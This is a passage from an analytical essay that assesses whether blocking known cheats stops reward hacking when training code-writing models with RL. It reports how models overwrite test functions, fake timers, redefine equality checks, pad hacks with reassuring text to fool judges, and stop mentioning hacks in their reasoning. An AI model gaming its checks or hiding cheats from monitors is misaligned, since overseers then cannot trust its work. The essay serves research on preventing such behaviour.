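Here $C$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and the speed-up is capped at 3. They also dropped training samples in which the share was below 0.3, and some in which it was just above. Together these changes substantially increased the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference.

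The new term can favour slow code, because a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the time. The formula doesn't guarantee that the speed-up term dominates, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does because the share can't exceed 1. A program that runs at half the reference speed, with generated kernels taking up 90% of the time, scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, while a program with a trivial kernel and unchanged speed scores about 2.

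*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inspects the code itself. A rule-based program checks that the answer defines and calls a Triton kernel and flags calculations left to PyTorch. A language model then judges whether the kernel performs the required task. An answer that fails either test gets no reward, whereas Unsloth's notebook subtracts a penalty but keeps the points for correctness and speed. Two reward-hacking answers tie at zero, so training reinforces neither.

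Liu and colleagues criticize Woo and colleagues' language-model judge as imprecise and prefer evidence from running the code. The two methods complement each other, since execution records prove that a kernel ran and a judge can reject one that ran but did nothing useful.

Woo and colleagues scored several models with and without the functionality checks. The figures below are the percentage of KernelBench tasks where a model produced at least one correct answer in ten attempts. AutoTriton is an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-120b is the larger version of the model in Unsloth's notebooks.

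| Model | Single operation, without checks | Single operation, with checks | Combined operations, without checks | Combined operations, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 81% | 81% | 15% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

The table compares ways of scoring finished models, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed to TritonRL's training. TritonRL relied very little on shortcuts for single operations, the only tasks used in this version's reinforcement learning. On combined operations, it still used PyTorch for much of the work, even though its training had not rewarded this. Training on combined operations instead of single ones lowered the checked success rate on combined operations from 23% to 16%. Woo and colleagues suggest that the model produced too few successful answers on these tasks for training to reinforce.

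## Does blocking known cheats solve reward hacking?

Unsloth answers the question "Can you counter reward hacking?" with "Yes!", and reports that with its countermeasures in place the model writes "genuinely optimized" matrix multiplication kernels. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. The four listed cheats are the only ones that matter.
2. Each countermeasure stops the cheat it targets.
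3. A model that can't cheat will learn to write faster code.

The assumption that each countermeasure works is false for the code in *Han 2025*, where a function can still reuse stored results and falsify the clock. The other two assumptions need separate evidence.

### Are the listed cheats the only ones that matter?

The published matrix multiplication run produces only about 200 functions, which is too few to rule out rare cheats. If a cheat has the same chance of appearing in each function, not finding it in 200 functions shows only that this chance is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

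Much rarer cheats can come to dominate a longer run. *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by the researchers Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The harness checked each solution by calling `run_tests()`, a function that the model's code could replace with its own version. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of answers. Within 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct answers in every run. Each step used 256 answers, so at the initial rate the exploit appeared about once every four steps. A cheat that rare would have about a one in six chance of appearing at least once among Unsloth's 200 functions.

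People looking for cheats also miss some. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* compares two ways of searching the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, inspecting unusually high scores and having another model review the transcripts. Together they found five cheating runs, but only two were found by both methods. METR also describes a cheat by o3 that isn't on Unsloth's list, in which the model redefined the equality test so that any output would match the right answer.

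Unsloth's prompt doesn't show gpt-oss the scoring code, which does make unlisted cheats less likely. METR found that o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could read the whole scoring function as on another set, although differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

### Evidence that the kernels are optimized

"Genuinely optimized" implies both that the code doesn't cheat and that it is faster than what the model wrote before training. Blocking cheats supports only the first claim. Code that doesn't cheat could still be no faster than the untrained model's, a real possibility here because gpt-oss-20b already used the standard trick before training.

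Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) say in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a good test environment must leave room for honest improvement once the loophole is closed. Unsloth doesn't show that its task does. It publishes no running times for the generated functions, before or after training. The speed figures on its gpt-oss page, such as three times faster inference, describe Unsloth's own software.

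A convincing test would train the model several times with the countermeasures and several times without them, then time the resulting functions, and the untrained model's, in a separate harness that none of them could manipulate. If the model cheated only in the runs without countermeasures, that would show that the countermeasures prevented cheating. If the honest functions also ran faster than the untrained model's, training would have taught the model something about the task. The design is practical, since Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their check on GPU kernels, and Unsloth's task takes much less compute.

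### An independent run on 2048

There is more public evidence of honest learning for 2048. Oh (2025), in *GPT-OSS 2048 Strategy Generator (GRPO Fine-tuned)*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes a run of 1,000 steps on 6 by 6 boards with settings that match Unsloth's tutorial. It took about 12 hours on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Oh reports three checkpoints:

| Training step | Games won | Average score | Largest tile |
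|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 5,674 | 512 |
| 900 | 100% | 22,794 | 2,048 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 27,138 | 2,048 |

The model apparently learned to write strategies that win, and the one Oh prints doesn't cheat. It looks for tiles that can slide into an empty cell and picks a direction in a fixed order: up, left, right, down. It never checks for equal tiles to merge. This simple rule can still win more than half its games, which shows how easy the larger board is to win.

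The drop from 100% to 60% may mean very little. Oh doesn't say how many games each test included, and reports the same 60% for the final checkpoint and the printed strategy, which suggests that each checkpoint's score comes from a single strategy. If each test had ten games, six wins would be compatible with a true win rate from 26% to 88%, and ten wins with any rate above 69%.

Oh's results support the assumption that a model can learn the task without cheating, at least in a game with plenty of room for improvement. They don't show that the import check had any effect, because Oh reports no run without it.

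### The case for repairing the harness

The best argument for Unsloth's "Yes!" is that a harness can block cheats without a complete list of them. If the harness gives the model's code no access to the clock, the reference answer or earlier results, any cheat that relies on that access earns no reward, even if nobody anticipated it or detects the attempt.

Matrix multiplication suits this approach unusually well because the harness can run the function in a separate process and needs only the returned product and its arrival time. The harness could also prevent library calls by running that process in a copy of Python without NumPy or Torch installed. Any attempt to import them would then fail, so no penalty would be needed.

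*Steering RL Training* compares training with a loophole open and closed, which Unsloth does not do, though it uses a different task. After training with the loophole open, Qwen3-4B reward hacked in about 79% of test answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. After training on the same problems with the loophole closed, it hacked in about 0% of answers, even though the loophole was open during testing. It also solved more problems than before training. The loophole resembles the one that exposes Unsloth's clock because in both, the model's code can overwrite part of the program that scores it.

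This argument supports a narrower claim than Unsloth's. It applies to a thoroughly repaired harness, which the code in *Han 2025* is not, and to tasks where a program can recognize success. Wong and colleagues also trained a model to write short biographies, rewarding detail, accuracy and quality. The model learned to invent facts because the extra detail raised its reward more than the errors lowered it. No simple repair to the harness would fix this, because scoring a biography requires judging whether each statement is true.

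### Detecting and penalizing hacks

The alternative is to leave the loophole open and use a monitor, which is a model or probe that checks outputs or internal activity for signs of reward hacking. Training can then subtract a penalty from the rewards of flagged answers or leave those answers out of the update. *Steering RL Training* calls the second method screening.

In *Steering RL Training*, a perfect monitor kept hacking at about 0% when used for penalties and at 0.9% when used for screening. The models trained this way also solved slightly more problems than the one trained without the loophole. But the monitor relied on the full set of genuine tests, and a harness that can run those tests safely doesn't need a monitor.

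The imperfect monitors gave mixed results over three runs each. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking occurred in one of the three runs. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as a judge, and its accuracy fell to about 50% during training. When the team used it for screening, hacking occurred in two of the three runs.

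Wong and colleagues extended this work to ten runs per setting and twice as many steps, with worse results. Even with a penalty from an ordinary probe or judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. The earlier probe probably worked better because it was trained on examples of this exact exploit, while the new one was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the exploit itself, it suppressed hacking again. But a developer who already has examples of an exploit can usually repair the harness instead, in this case by stopping the model's code from replacing `run_tests()`.

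A short calculation shows how accurate a monitor has to be. In their coding task, an answer earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and the standard penalty is also 3. Let $a$ be the monitor's accuracy on both hacks and honest answers, and $s$ the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. The average rewards are then

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

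With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.35$, these give 0.8 for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt, the values that Wong and colleagues report. Honesty pays better when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

so a model that solves 35% of problems needs a monitor with more than 82.5% accuracy. If it solved only 20%, the threshold would be 90%.

The formula assumes that the monitor makes mistakes at random, but real monitors make systematic mistakes, which training can exploit. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. As models trained against the language-model judge, their hacks more often included reassuring text. Explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29% of hacks, and printed test cases with labels from 5% to 21%. In the runs they examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy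 of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Adding a second judge may therefore help less than its accuracy on ordinary examples suggests.

Light penalties did not reduce hacking, but when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers.

Easier problems helped even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs hacked on the hardest dataset, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where it solved 49%. GRPO's formula offers a plausible explanation. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group earn the same high reward and the rest earn the same low one, each successful answer has an advantage of

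$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-k)}{Gk}}$$

In a group of 16 responses, a hack alongside three honest successes gets an advantage of 1.68. With seven honest successes, the hack's advantage falls to 0.97, so training reinforces it less. More honest successes wouldn't help in the same way in Unsloth's notebook, although gpt-oss-20b already writes correct functions, because a cheat there gets a higher speed score than an honest success instead of tying with it.

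Monitors are most useful where fixing the environment is impractical. In the biography task, an ordinary judge did not reduce hacking. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging answers, combined with easier prompts, fully suppressed hacking, cutting its rate by 86 percentage points. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

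Unsloth uses both repairs and penalties. Emptying the global variables is a repair because it removes access to the notebook's data. The −20 score for a forbidden import is a penalty for a hack that a fixed rule detects. Reassuring comments don't change what the rule detects, but the model can still earn reward by reaching compiled code in ways the rule allows, such as through `ctypes`.

### When penalties teach concealment

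METR warned in June 2025 that penalizing hacks detected by a monitor could teach models to cheat more subtly, because hacks the monitor misses still earn reward. METR suggests using the monitor only to find exploits, then fixing the scoring function instead of penalizing the model.

Google later reported on a training run in which the scoring process could see the model's written reasoning, so the reward directly influenced what the model wrote there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

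Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Unsloth's reward functions are designed to score the code and not the reasoning, so they avoid putting this direct pressure on the reasoning. The reasoning may still become less revealing, since Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalizing outputs alone had that effect. A developer extending the notebook should therefore read samples of the code even after the reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts.

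### How much depends on the model

Even a thorough repair of one harness doesn't show whether the model will cheat in the next. Two studies of gpt-oss-20b are relevant, but they used other tasks and don't measure how often the model cheats in Unsloth's notebook.

In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, gpt-oss-20b cheated unprompted far more often than Qwen 3 32B. When asked to find exploits, both models found about the same share, so they differed mainly in readiness to cheat rather than ability. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's lower readiness to cheat is also why its Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning.

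But the even smaller Qwen3-4B hacked in every unprotected run of *Steering RL Training*. The exploit there was simple, and the prompt named the function to replace, whereas EleutherAI's exploits varied widely in difficulty. A model family that seems unlikely to cheat in one harness can quickly learn to cheat in another.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching gpt-oss-20b good principles beforehand would protect it from reward hacking. They trained the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They measured the effect with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

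Without the constitution, gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to hack, even when about a quarter of each training step still rewarded following it, so its principles had little effect where the reward directly opposed them. On a different set of short writing tasks, however, these models still hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b after the same reinforcement learning.

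The low starting rate of 3% suggests that rewards did more to produce the cheating than any strong habit in the original model. This makes repairs during training more important, because the model applied what it had learned to tasks outside its training set. But every environment in this experiment was hackable, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training, where only some are.

Character training may also have made the remaining hacks harder to catch. Khursheed and colleagues tried three language-model monitors on a second set of contradictory tasks, drawn from real software projects. All three caught a smaller share of hacks by the constitution-trained models than by gpt-oss-20b. The constitution-trained models appeared to cheat more on tasks where cheating is hard to recognize.
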